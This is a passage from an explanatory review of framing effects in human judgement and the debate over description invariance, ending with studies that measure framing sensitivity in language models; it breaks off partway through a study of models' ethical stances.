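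In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death. On average, they put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to a natural cause at 58%. For the separate causes, the averages were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause. These three categories cover every natural death and do not overlap, so their probabilities should also add up to 58%, but they add up to 73%.

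An invented example shows how the theory produces such a gap. Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has 4, so a person judges the probability of natural causes to be 6/10, or 60%. When the question lists the natural causes separately, heart disease has a support of 3, cancer 2 and other natural causes 4. Their total is 9, so the judged probability of natural causes rises to 9/13, or about 69%.

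Asking about each cause separately can raise the total further. A person who judges heart disease alone compares it with a vague alternative, "anything else". If the alternatives were listed, they would have a total support of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, and heart disease would get 3/13, or 23%. If "anything else" has a support of only 8, heart disease gets 3/11, or 27%. Every other cause on the list also gets a higher probability when it is compared with a vague alternative.

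A person who bet according to the students' average estimates could be guaranteed to lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a randomly chosen death turns out to have a particular cause. The person would pay a total of $73 for three tickets, one each on heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and would sell a single ticket on natural causes for $58. If the death is natural, they collect $100 and pay out $100. Otherwise no ticket pays, so they lose $15 either way. Philosophers often use bets of this kind to explain why incoherent beliefs are a fault even when nobody knows which of them is wrong.

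The students' estimate from the longer list was nevertheless closer to the truth, since more than 90% of American deaths at the time had natural causes. Describing a possibility in more detail can therefore make beliefs more accurate while also showing that they are inconsistent.

Doctors make similar judgements. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave physicians at Stanford a description of a woman with abdominal pain and asked for the probabilities of possible diagnoses. When the list had two named diagnoses and "none of the above", physicians gave that last category 50% on average. Another group, whose list named three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The longer list added no information about the patient, and the physicians had presumably heard of all the diseases.

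One explanation is that people judge by whatever possibilities come to mind, and nobody can think of all of them at once. A more complicated explanation is that the longer list carried information, because readers could infer that whoever wrote it thought those diseases worth considering. That inference is reasonable for a real colleague's list, but it is harder to apply to the causes of death, because every student already knew that people die of cancer.

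### When listing possibilities lowers the total

Unpacking an event into examples can make it seem less likely, as Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004. They asked some people for the probability that a death was due to disease, and others for the probability that it was due to pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. The two questions cover the same deaths, but people gave lower probabilities in response to the second. This result contradicts support theory, which implies that unpacking should never do this.

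The reason seems to be that the list directs attention away from the diseases people usually think of as causes of death, such as heart disease and cancer, and toward less common ones. The phrase "any other disease" is too vague to bring the common ones back to mind. When Sloman and colleagues listed typical examples instead, people gave about the same probability as with no list.

This is a problem for the original form of the theory, in which a list adds support to what people had already considered. A list can also replace what they would have considered without it. Equivalent descriptions can still have different support, but to predict which will have more, researchers need to know which possibilities people would have thought of themselves.

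There are also exceptions to the theory's rule that when people judge A against B in one question and B against A in another, the two probabilities add up to 1. The rule follows from the formula because both probabilities use the same two levels of support. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz tested it in 1999 with questions on subjects most people know very little about. For example, they asked for the probability that petrol has a higher freezing point than alcohol and, in a separate question, the probability that alcohol has the higher one. They ruled out a tie, but the average answers added up to less than 1. People seem to have concentrated on the possibility in the question, found little evidence for it, and given it a low probability without considering that they had just as little evidence for the alternative.

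This result is close to a pure framing effect on belief. Saying that petrol probably does not freeze first gives the same information as saying that alcohol probably does. Neither outcome is better or worse for anyone, so preferences, attitudes to risk and a liking for good news cannot explain the effect.

### Deaths per 10,000

The format of a number can also affect how people judge a claim. In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi asked students to rate how risky various causes of death were, and gave the number of deaths either per 100 people or per 10,000. Students rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100.

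The first description gives a death rate of 12.86% and the second 24.14%, so students gave the higher rating to a disease that was about half as deadly. This result is stronger than an ordinary framing effect, in which ratings differ between equivalent descriptions such as "12.86 out of 100" and "1,286 out of 10,000". Here the effect of the format outweighed a large difference in the facts. Students apparently responded to the number of deaths and paid too little attention to the size of the group.

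Yamagishi asked students to rate risk, which is less exact than probability. "Risky" might mean dreadful as well as likely, and the students had no common standard for how much risk each number on the scale meant. But neither meaning of "risky" is a reason to rate the lower death rate as the greater risk. People can also easily correct this mistake once they see both figures in the same format.

Changing the format can also make judgements more consistent. Tversky and Koehler asked some of their students for frequencies, such as the percentage of last year's deaths that were due to cancer, instead of the probability that a single death was due to cancer. The estimates for the separate causes still added up to more than the estimate for all natural causes, but the excess was somewhat smaller than with probabilities.

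### Less liked but more believed

In attribute framing, negative wording makes people think less of whatever it describes, such as beef, a treatment or a basketball player. In most of the experiments on truth, negative wording makes a statement more believable. Saying that "15% die" may therefore make a treatment seem worse and the figure more credible.

Negative wording raises ratings of truth, so the associations of unpleasant words can't simply spread to whatever the experimenter asks about. One explanation of attribute framing holds that they do, but it predicts lower ratings of truth, because being true is a good quality in a statement. People must distinguish between a statement and the situation it describes, even if the wording affects their opinion of both.

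Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, measured how the wording of a statistic affects people's view of the situation it describes. In January 2020, they surveyed 3,510 people chosen to represent the American population. About half read one statistic about a social problem, for example that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, or that 80% live close enough. The other topics were school dropouts, unsafe drinking water and plastic in fish.

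| Reaction, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Negative wording | Positive wording | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.73 | 3.06 | 0.36 |
| Worry | 3.92 | 3.45 | 0.26 |
| Seriousness of the problem | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| Priority for government | 4.57 | 4.29 | 0.16 |

The overall measure of concern was higher under the negative wording for all four topics, and the effect was largest for plastic in fish. Sahn and colleagues suggest that people may be more concerned partly because they are more likely to believe negative figures. They did not ask whether participants believed the statistics, so the effects on belief and concern may instead be independent.

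The remaining participants also read about a proposed policy, described, for example, as either raising the share of people living near a hospital from 80% to 90% or lowering the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. Negative statistics made people angrier about a problem, but the wording made no detectable difference to whether these participants approved of the policy, would support a petition or would volunteer to help.

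George Quattrone and Amos Tversky did find an effect on policy choices in an older experiment, which Sahn and colleagues describe. Participants compared two economic policies that differed in employment and inflation. The policy with more jobs was chosen by 46% of participants when they saw employment rates (90% and 95%) and by 64% when they saw unemployment rates (10% and 5%). The unemployment rates may have been more persuasive because five percentage points is half of 10 but only a small fraction of 90. Sahn and colleagues' participants considered one policy at a time, so they had no second figure to compare it with.

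Saying how often a vaccine works in a public health leaflet should make readers like the vaccine more, but may make them trust the figure less. Lindgren and colleagues point out that this loss of trust is close to zero among readers whose opinions already suit the positive wording. It is largest among the vaccine's opponents, who are usually the people its writer most needs to convince.

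## Arguments and surveys on whether frame-dependence is an error

Whether readers of such a leaflet are making an error depends on whether rationality requires description invariance. Experiments show that people's answers change with the wording, but we need a further argument to show that they shouldn't.

### The case for calling it an error

Tversky and Kahneman put invariance in the same class as dominance. Because people violate invariance, the two concluded in 1986 that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", as McKenzie and colleagues report. A theory of how people choose has to allow for the framing effects that a theory of how they should choose has to forbid.

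One argument that frame-dependence is an error assumes a person whose preferences rank every pair of options and contain no cycles. In a short list of options, one will nearly always be best for that person, because exact ties are rare. If the wording tells the person nothing about the options, the same one is best under both wordings. Somebody who picks A under one wording and B under the other has therefore failed to pick the best option at least once. Consistency tests are useful because researchers can reach this conclusion by checking whether two answers agree, even though they seldom know which option would suit a participant better.

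Frame-dependence can also lead to bad decisions. When Tversky and Kahneman gave people a pair of decisions, one about a gain and one about a loss, most chose a combination that was worse in every outcome than another available to them. And if a patient accepts surgery when the doctor quotes the number of survivors but refuses it when the doctor quotes the number of deaths, though both figures give the same information, then whether the patient has the operation depends on wording that has no bearing on how long they will live.

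Critics can always reply that the two versions were not the same problem. Kahneman answered them in 2000 with a more lenient test, which McKenzie and colleagues quote. On this test, people violate invariance only if they regard the problems as the same and still answer differently. One of the two definitions from 1986 also leaves that judgement to the person choosing. A violation on this test is harder to dismiss, because it relies on the chooser's own standard instead of a logician's.

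Kahneman and Tversky expected most people to fail this test. They wrote in 1984 that people are typically puzzled when they see their conflicting answers. Even after rereading the disease problem, people want to avoid risk when the outcomes are described as lives saved and take risks when they are described as lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman's Nobel Prize biography of 2002 describes people who show framing effects as wishing their minds could avoid them. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that these are anecdotes. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people they asked, or how many of them thought they had made an error.

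### Options that a person has not ranked

The argument that frame-dependence is an error assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, deny that rationality requires this. A person may value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10 without having an exact price at which they would stop wanting it, and it's hard to see why they should have one.

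Leaving two options unranked is different from finding them equal. Someone who valued the mug at exactly $7 would prefer $7.01 to it, but someone who has no ranking between the mug and $7 still has none when the offer rises to $7.01 or $8.

McKenzie and colleagues give an example with two features, one of which matters two to three times as much as the other. Suppose the options are flats, scored for quiet and for light. A flat's value is *w* times its quiet score plus its light score, and the person's values determine only that *w* is from 2 to 3. One flat is better than another if its value is higher for every *w* in that range.

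| Flats compared (quiet, light) | Values if *w* = 2 | Values if *w* = 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) and (4, 6) | 15 and 14 | 20 and 18 | The first is better |
| (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) | 15 and 15.5 | 20 and 19.5 | None |
| (5, 5.2) and (4, 7.5) | 15.2 and 15.5 | 20.2 and 19.5 | None |

If one wording tips this person towards (5, 5) and an equivalent wording tips them towards (4, 7.5), neither choice goes against their values. The last row improves the first flat slightly, but that still doesn't settle which flat to choose. Taking (4, 6) over (5, 5), however, would be an error under any wording.

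The same flats also show a limit of this defence. Suppose the person owns (5, 5.2) and, under one wording, swaps it for (4, 7.5). Later, under another wording, they swap that for (5, 5). Each swap was between unranked flats, yet they end up with a flat that is as quiet as the first but darker. McKenzie and colleagues concede that choices can be harmless one by one and harmful in combination, and they cite the costly pair of decisions about gains and losses as an example. They reply that people often keep later, related choices consistent with an arbitrary first one, which would protect them, and that traps like Tversky and Kahneman's may be rare outside the laboratory. Both replies are plausible, but they are claims about how people behave and need evidence.

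The possibility that people hadn't ranked the options also doesn't justify every choice in the earlier experiments. Most people chose the worse of Tversky and Kahneman's two marble lotteries, which violated the principle of dominance. That principle doesn't assume that preferences are complete.

The disease problem is less clear. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average would see a tie and might choose either, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. But exact ties cannot be the whole explanation, because in the Chinese experiment on polluted water the framing effect persisted even when the gamble was better or worse on average than the sure option. This would happen if people left a wide range of options unranked, but also if they didn't pay attention to the numbers. Incomplete preferences also don't predict the direction of the effect, since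 they would equally permit people to gamble when outcomes are described as lives saved and choose the sure option when they are described as deaths.

People can feel undecided because their values leave the question open, or because their values settle it but they haven't worked out how. A patient who can't choose between surgery and radiation, for example, might see after an hour with the figures that one clearly suits their priorities better. McKenzie and colleagues recognise this distinction, and their defence is strongest when a person's values leave the question open. But an experimenter who sees only two conflicting answers can't tell which situation produced them.

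Sher and McKenzie trace incomplete rankings to imprecise values, as in the example of the flats, and to conflicts between values. Their example of a conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Each duty clearly favours a different option, and the student has no higher principle for deciding between them.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

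The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez bases a more ambitious defence of framing on conflicts like this. Ivanković (2022) describes this defence in a review of Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again*. The main example is the Greek king Agamemnon, who must either bring about the death of his daughter Iphigenia or fail his ships and people. He sees her death both as following the will of the goddess Artemis and as murdering his daughter. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his people, but he prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that the obedience and the murder are the same act.

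Ordinary circular preferences are a standard sign of irrationality because of the money pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could keep paying a little for each swap until they were bankrupt. Bermúdez calls Agamemnon's preferences "quasi-cyclical" and thinks they can be rational, because each description draws attention to a genuine reason and a king who saw only one of them would be missing something important about his decision. On this view, rationality sometimes requires sensitivity to both frames, whereas incomplete preferences made it only permissible.

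Ivanković also recounts Bermúdez's example of George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell thought of the enemy soldiers as fascists until he saw one running away half-dressed and thought of him as a fellow human being. Bermúdez thinks that Orwell could rationally keep both views in mind even after deciding whether to shoot.

Bermúdez agrees that people are irrational if they learn that the two labels on the beef are equivalent, or that the two versions of the disease problem give the same survival figures, and still don't adjust their preferences. So even if the argument about Agamemnon succeeds, it does not overturn Tversky and Kahneman's verdict on their own experiments.

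In 2022, a journal published 27 commentaries on Bermúdez's position, together with a reply, *Frames and rationality*. I think the most damaging of the objections considered here comes from the philosopher Joe Lau.

Lau's *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* suggests that Agamemnon has only preferences that hold when all else is equal. Such preferences can conflict without being circular. A traveller may prefer cheap flights to expensive ones and short flights to long ones, and then find that the cheap flight is long. The traveller hasn't yet decided how to weigh price against length.

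Ivanković similarly questions whether Agamemnon's attitudes are preferences or only aspects of a hard decision. If they were strong enough to move him to act, someone could money-pump him by describing the death as obedience, then as murder, and charging him each time he changed his mind. If they are weaker than that, he can't be pumped, but he also doesn't yet prefer anything overall.

Lau adds that one could treat framed acts as the options people choose between. Killing Iphigenia as obedience and killing her as murder would then be different options, and valuing them differently would not violate invariance. A serious drawback is that any framing effect could be excused in the same way. The approach also fits the story badly, since Agamemnon can't obey without killing her.

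Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez barely discusses whether the paired descriptions are equivalent, and that if they are not, nothing follows about framing or rationality. Agamemnon's descriptions are clearly not logically equivalent. A father could murder his daughter without a goddess asking for it, so "following Artemis's will" includes a fact that "murdering his daughter" does not. For someone who already knows both facts, the example is closer to emphasis framing.

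Żuradzki (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that Bermúdez concedes too much, because reasons, including moral ones, may also explain the shifts in many of the classic experiments. Somebody might think, for instance, that accepting 400 certain deaths is worse than failing to rescue 400 people. But a person who sees both versions of the disease problem can think of the outcome either way in each version. The reasons could then justify either choice, but they could justify switching only if the person's values don't settle which reason is weightier. The defence therefore depends on incomplete preferences, which is how Sher and McKenzie think Bermúdez's argument should be understood. They admit that nobody has a settled theory of how a rational person should reconcile conflicting values.

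### Equivalent sentences with different topics

Another way to defend people who are swayed by framing is to deny that logically equivalent sentences have the same content. The simplest argument for this is Geurts's substitution test, which puts "it's good that" in front of each version of the sure option. The test does reveal a difference, but the difference may come from the word "good", which prompts a comparison. Saving 200 people is good compared with saving nobody, and 400 deaths are bad compared with none. A reader can notice that the sentences prompt different comparisons and still know that they report the same outcome.

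The test is also very demanding, because few pairs of phrases are interchangeable in every sentence, especially sentences about what somebody believes. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) starts from a pair that is not. Physicians tend to believe that certain lung cancer patients should have surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate, but not that they should have surgery with 10% mortality in the first month.

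Standard logics of belief can't represent such physicians. These logics treat the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes one automatically believes the other. Berto and Özgün consider several familiar reasons why real people fall short of this and find that none explains the physicians' case. The arithmetic is easy, and both sentences are short. The physicians also know what mortality is, whereas King William III could believe that England would avoid war without believing that it would avoid nuclear war because he had no idea what a nuclear weapon was.

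Berto and Özgün's solution is to give each sentence a topic as well as a set of possible worlds. "The survival rate is 90%" and "the mortality is 10%" are true in the same worlds, but their topics differ. They combine this with the distinction between long-term memory, which is large, and working memory, which is small. A belief is active when it is in working memory and passive when it is only stored in long-term memory. A physician who reads the survival figure can actively believe it while the equivalent belief about mortality, and everything that usually comes with it, stays passive.

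In the logic, "not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own, so "John is handsome" and "John isn't handsome" are both about John's looks. This rule allows a rough test of whether framing depends only on topic. By the same reasoning, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will not be saved" both seem to be about how many people are saved, so if only topic mattered, people should respond to them alike. But DeKay's participants gambled more often when the sure option was that 400 would not be saved. Differences in topic therefore can't explain every framing effect. Berto and Özgün don't claim that they do, and they mention word order, emphasis and subtle hints from the speaker as other sources.

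Their account also explains framing without justifying it. They describe people whose beliefs depend on framing as having limited minds, unlike the perfect reasoners of economic theory. A physician reading about survival may understandably forget about mortality, but that lapse is not a reason to recommend surgery. Forgetting should also stop being an excuse once both sentences are on the same page, because both topics are then in working memory.

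*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) handles the same lung cancer figures differently, by treating options as pieces of language. "68 patients are alive after a year" and "32 patients have died within a year" therefore start out as separate statements, and someone who hasn't connected them can respond differently to each. On this account, framing effects arise when people don't draw an inference, which again sounds more like a shortcoming than something they are entitled to do.

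Intentions may offer a better case for treating equivalent descriptions differently. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person who intends one thing need not intend everything they know to be equivalent to it. An official who chooses the sure programme may intend that 200 people live without intending that 400 die, even while knowing that the two are equivalent. This could affect how we judge the official's character, but it doesn't explain why the official should choose a different programme when a colleague mentions the deaths.

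### What people say when they see both versions

Deborah Frisch ran Kahneman's lenient test in 1993. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Frisch gave people both versions of the disease problem and asked those who had answered them differently whether the versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did, so many of these people saw their own inconsistency as an error, but many did not.

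McKenzie and colleagues report three newer experiments, without giving their sample sizes. In one, participants read about a patient considering a treatment that cures 80% of people and leaves 20% sick. A pie chart showed the results, to make it clear that both figures describe the same thing. Participants then said whether it would be a mistake for the patient to be influenced by which figure the doctor quoted. Just over half thought that being influenced would be in the patient's best interest. Before answering, some participants read an argument for invariance, some read an argument that the doctor's wording reveals an opinion, some read both and some read neither. The arguments made no significant difference to their answers.

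Another of the three is the ground-beef experiment, in which people rated how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market and 45% gave different ratings to the two labels. The experimenters then put the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let people change their ratings. Only 15% of participants did, mostly to make their ratings match. Even if all of them came from the 45%, about two thirds of the inconsistent participants kept their original ratings. After participants read arguments on both sides, another 2% made changes.

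The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. In the gain frame, 71% of people chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of individuals showed a framing effect. This time the argument against invariance was that a hard problem allows several reasonable goals, such as making sure someone survives or keeping the chance that everyone does. In this experiment and the beef one, participants rated how reasonable it is to respond differently to the two versions.

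| Who gave the rating | Beef, before arguments (midpoint 6) | Beef, after arguments (midpoint 6) | Disease problem (midpoint 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who showed a framing effect | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| People who did not | 3.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The beef ratings used an 11-point scale, and the disease ratings ran from −3 to 3. The arguments barely changed the disease ratings. People who show framing effects therefore tend to find them mildly reasonable, which is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's description of people who wish their minds worked differently.

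One reason for caution is that people who had just given two different answers had a motive to call that reasonable. The figures for the disease problem also come only from the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly difficult question about the arguments, and these participants may think differently from the rest. Finally, "reasonable" can mean just "understandable", so someone could call it reasonable to be swayed by wording and still prefer not to be.

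### Letting a rule choose

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) used a method that gives people more reason to think about what they want. It asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they would let various rules make choices for them. Under transitivity, for example, a participant who had picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically receive A in a choice between A and C, instead of making that choice personally. The lotteries paid up to $30, and any decision could be the one that determined a participant's payment.

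Participants then chose among lotteries that the experimenters had selected because people's choices among them often break the rules. Finally, the experimenters showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

About 85% of participants accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as one that picks C over A, so people weren't agreeing to just anything. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and changed neither 37% of the time.

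| Rule | Accepted it | Times they broke it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a third option doesn't alter the choice between two | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% |
| A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't alter the choice | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% |
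| Replacing that shared third lottery doesn't alter the choice | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% |
| Make the same choice every time | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% |

None of these rules is description invariance, so the results don't directly contradict those of McKenzie and colleagues. The closest rule, making the same choice every time, applies to repeated questions rather than reworded ones. Participants corrected most of their violations of this rule, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found no clear evidence that they corrected them more often than violations of the reversed rule. That comparison is weak because participants had broken the reversed rule only seven times.

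Bayle and colleagues reanalysed all six rules in this way. People were clearly more willing to correct their choices for the genuine rule than for the reversed one in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about adding a third option. They then tested the third-option rule on 451 new participants online and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

The rule about a third option is one of those that people most readily correct themselves to obey, which is awkward for the defence from incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this rule has the same flaw as description invariance, because it also assumes that people have ranked everything. People may want more consistency than rationality demands, or they may have ranked these simple lotteries after all.

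Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to testing framing. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and showed them the same gambles in seven ways. Two of these resembled Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game. In one, the gamble was drawn in stages, and in the other, the chances were multiplied out. When students chose differently in different versions of the same gamble, the experimenters showed them both choices on one screen, asked whether it made sense to choose the same or differently, and let them revise.

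Among the 237 students who came back for a second session, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. These students revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so the question alone didn't make them change their minds. They may still have taken it as a hint that the experimenters wanted consistency.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students still chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed, in grey, what could have happened earlier but hadn't. Benjamin and colleagues connect this to reference points, since people may judge an outcome by comparing it with what might have been. If so, this inconsistency is related to the reference dependence that prospect theory uses to explain the disease problem. The connection is only suggestive, though, because the students never saw the same outcomes worded as gains and as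 losses.

Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from their methods. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, in which people first consider a rule in the abstract, with that of Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, who confront people directly. Bayle and colleagues report that in Humphrey and Kruse's work, people kept breaking the rule about mixing lotteries even after reading arguments for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants behaved similarly on that rule, correcting only 34% of their violations. People may also find a rule more attractive before they learn what they would have to give up to follow it.

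### What agreement can show about a norm

Kahneman's lenient test lets people judge whether their own choices were errors, so these surveys are directly relevant to it. By that standard, a framing effect is an error only for the people in Frisch's experiments who said the versions should be treated alike. The surveys also undermine the factual claim that people who show framing effects generally regret them.

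Survey results matter less if invariance is supposed to bind people whether or not they accept it. A majority could be wrong about invariance, as it can be about probability. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control also shows why it is risky to treat revision as proof. People who had accepted a reversed rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time.

Paul Slovic and Tversky suggested in 1974 that if a principle is rational, people should accept it more as they understand it better. By this standard, the small effect of arguments in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments is only weak evidence against invariance, because a paragraph of argument may not improve anybody's understanding. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that different paragraphs might have had different effects. Researchers who have studied these principles for decades still disagree about them, so understanding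 doesn't reliably lead people to accept or reject them.

The answers are also hard to interpret without knowing people's reasons. A participant who thinks the doctor's wording should influence the patient may be relying on information leakage, and so may one who rates beef against the rest of the market. Both can accept that descriptions carrying the same information deserve the same response, but deny that these descriptions carry the same information. Others may read the number of survivors as a minimum. People with incomplete preferences have an excuse for choosing inconsistently even when they fully understand both descriptions and neither contains hints.

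An experimenter could separate these reasons by describing both programmes completely, telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording, and asking them beforehand whether they wanted their first choice to apply to both versions. Anyone who agreed and then chose differently in the second version would have made an error by their own standard. Refusals would be harder to interpret, because people often dislike being bound by a rule even when they expect to follow it.

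## The same tests run on language models

People who see both wordings may remember their first answer, which makes it hard to test one person's consistency. Language models, programs that learn to continue text from human writing, avoid this problem. An experimenter can give a model each wording 30 times, starting a new conversation each time so that the model has no memory of the earlier ones. A clear gap between the two sets of answers then shows that the same model responds differently to the two wordings.

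A drawback of testing language models is that their training text probably includes the psychology literature. Many articles and textbooks reprint the disease problem along with its usual result, so a model may simply reproduce what it has absorbed about framing. *Framing Matters* (2026) says that work on language models tends to conflate framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts, and several recent studies do. None of the studies described here tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so their figures may not hold for current models.

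### The disease problem and its relatives

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a choice between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm that threatened equipment, and a wildfire. Each model answered each scenario 30 times in a gain frame and 30 times in a loss frame, without writing out any reasoning. In some runs, the model could first open as many as four cards with more details, such as the cost or the worst case.

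| Model | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

Most of these gaps without cards are larger than the 50-point gap Tversky and Kahneman found in classrooms. But the sure option had the usual incomplete wording, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two versions may not read as exact complements.

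The cards reduced the gap in most models. But most of the details counted against the gamble, which gave models a reason to choose the sure option under either wording, so the result doesn't show that information removes framing effects.

Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, almost all of their remaining gap came from the version of the outbreak scenario in which 400 people die. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps were 3 points or less. The version with 400 deaths is the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss frame, so the two models may have been completing a problem familiar from their training text. They may also have responded to the mention of deaths, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

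### A vote on who survives

In March 2026, Wang and Zhang reported a larger study in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models from 11 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, to imagine a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. In the first wording, whoever chooses A survives, and whoever chooses B dies if less than 50% choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B.

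Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B 4.3% of the time under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent and support this with a table of who lives and who dies, but the table includes outcomes that the wordings leave out. The first wording doesn't specify what happens to people who chose B if B reaches 50%, and the second doesn't specify that people who chose A survive if A wins. The second wording also has no rule for an exact tie.

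A reader can guess most of the missing parts, as readers of the disease problem can. But the second wording omits that A is safe, and the first omits that everyone can survive. DeKay's experiments with people showed that omissions like these can greatly enlarge a gap, so the 64.5-point gap here is poor evidence about the effect of choosing between equivalent descriptions.

### Questions with a correct answer

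Changed answers are easier to interpret when a question has only one correct answer. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 small arithmetic problems about two people. In one example, both clean for 28 hours a week but spread the hours differently over the days. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. The question was either neutral or contained "more", "less" or "equal".

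Although "she spent more" and "she spent less" are contradictory statements, questions that use them should get the same answer if they permit the same three answers, so a shift toward the word in the question is an error. In May 2025, Shafiei and colleagues collected answers from six models in the GPT, Claude and Qwen families, all of which are now old. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with the question at the end of the prompt. Each figure is a percentage of the problems for which that answer was wrong.

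| Question | Wrongly answered "more" | Wrongly answered "less" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 27% |
| Contained "more" | 82% | 16% |
| Contained "less" | 13% | 83% |

The larger models generally made fewer errors of this kind. Some of the errors may have come from how the models worded their answers. When models had to give their reasoning in a fixed format, they often did the sum correctly but reversed the comparison, writing that the first person spent less instead of writing that the second spent more. The scoring counted this as a wrong "less". Other prompts were not equivalent to the neutral question because they added a claim, such as that one person often spends more.

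*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a similar test, FramingQA, which covers law, finance, medicine and simulated robots. The researchers ran the written questions on nine open models from 2024 and 2025, in the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. In the simplest version, a model reads about someone's legal problem and picks one of four categories. The question names a category, as in "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?", but the four options and the correct choice stay the same.

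Mistral 7B chose correctly 88% of the time when the question named the right category and 28% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, the figures were 67% and 61%. With a neutral question, all nine models scored between 55% and 62%.

These versions have the same correct answer, but they may not convey the same information, because somebody who asks "Is this a consumer question?" usually has a reason to suspect that it is. The paper's example concerns a small claim against a shop, and its definition of a consumer problem includes small claims about the quality of service. A model that answers "consumer" may be taking a reasonable hint from the wording in a doubtful case.

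Other versions in FramingQA change the content of the question. One asks whether the problem is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The problem is a courts question, but the expected answer is no because the stated reason is wrong. Since this version also asks about the reason, a different answer to it is not evidence of a framing effect.

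These versions also count toward the paper's most striking result, that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. Each case had about 63 such versions on average. Overall, the models answered only 52% to 61% of them correctly, and guessing would get about 50%, so a perfect score on any case was very unlikely.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight small open models on questions about stereotypes, where the correct answer was always "unknown". Its measure of bias was about twice as high for negatively worded questions. But its leading example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", and either could be true without the other. In a second test, all eight models gave more harmful replies with positive wording, so the results don't show a general effect of negative words.

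### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to agree or disagree with statements about 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. One wording of the statement was "He should rob the store" and another was "He should not rob the store". Each model answered every wording 30 times.

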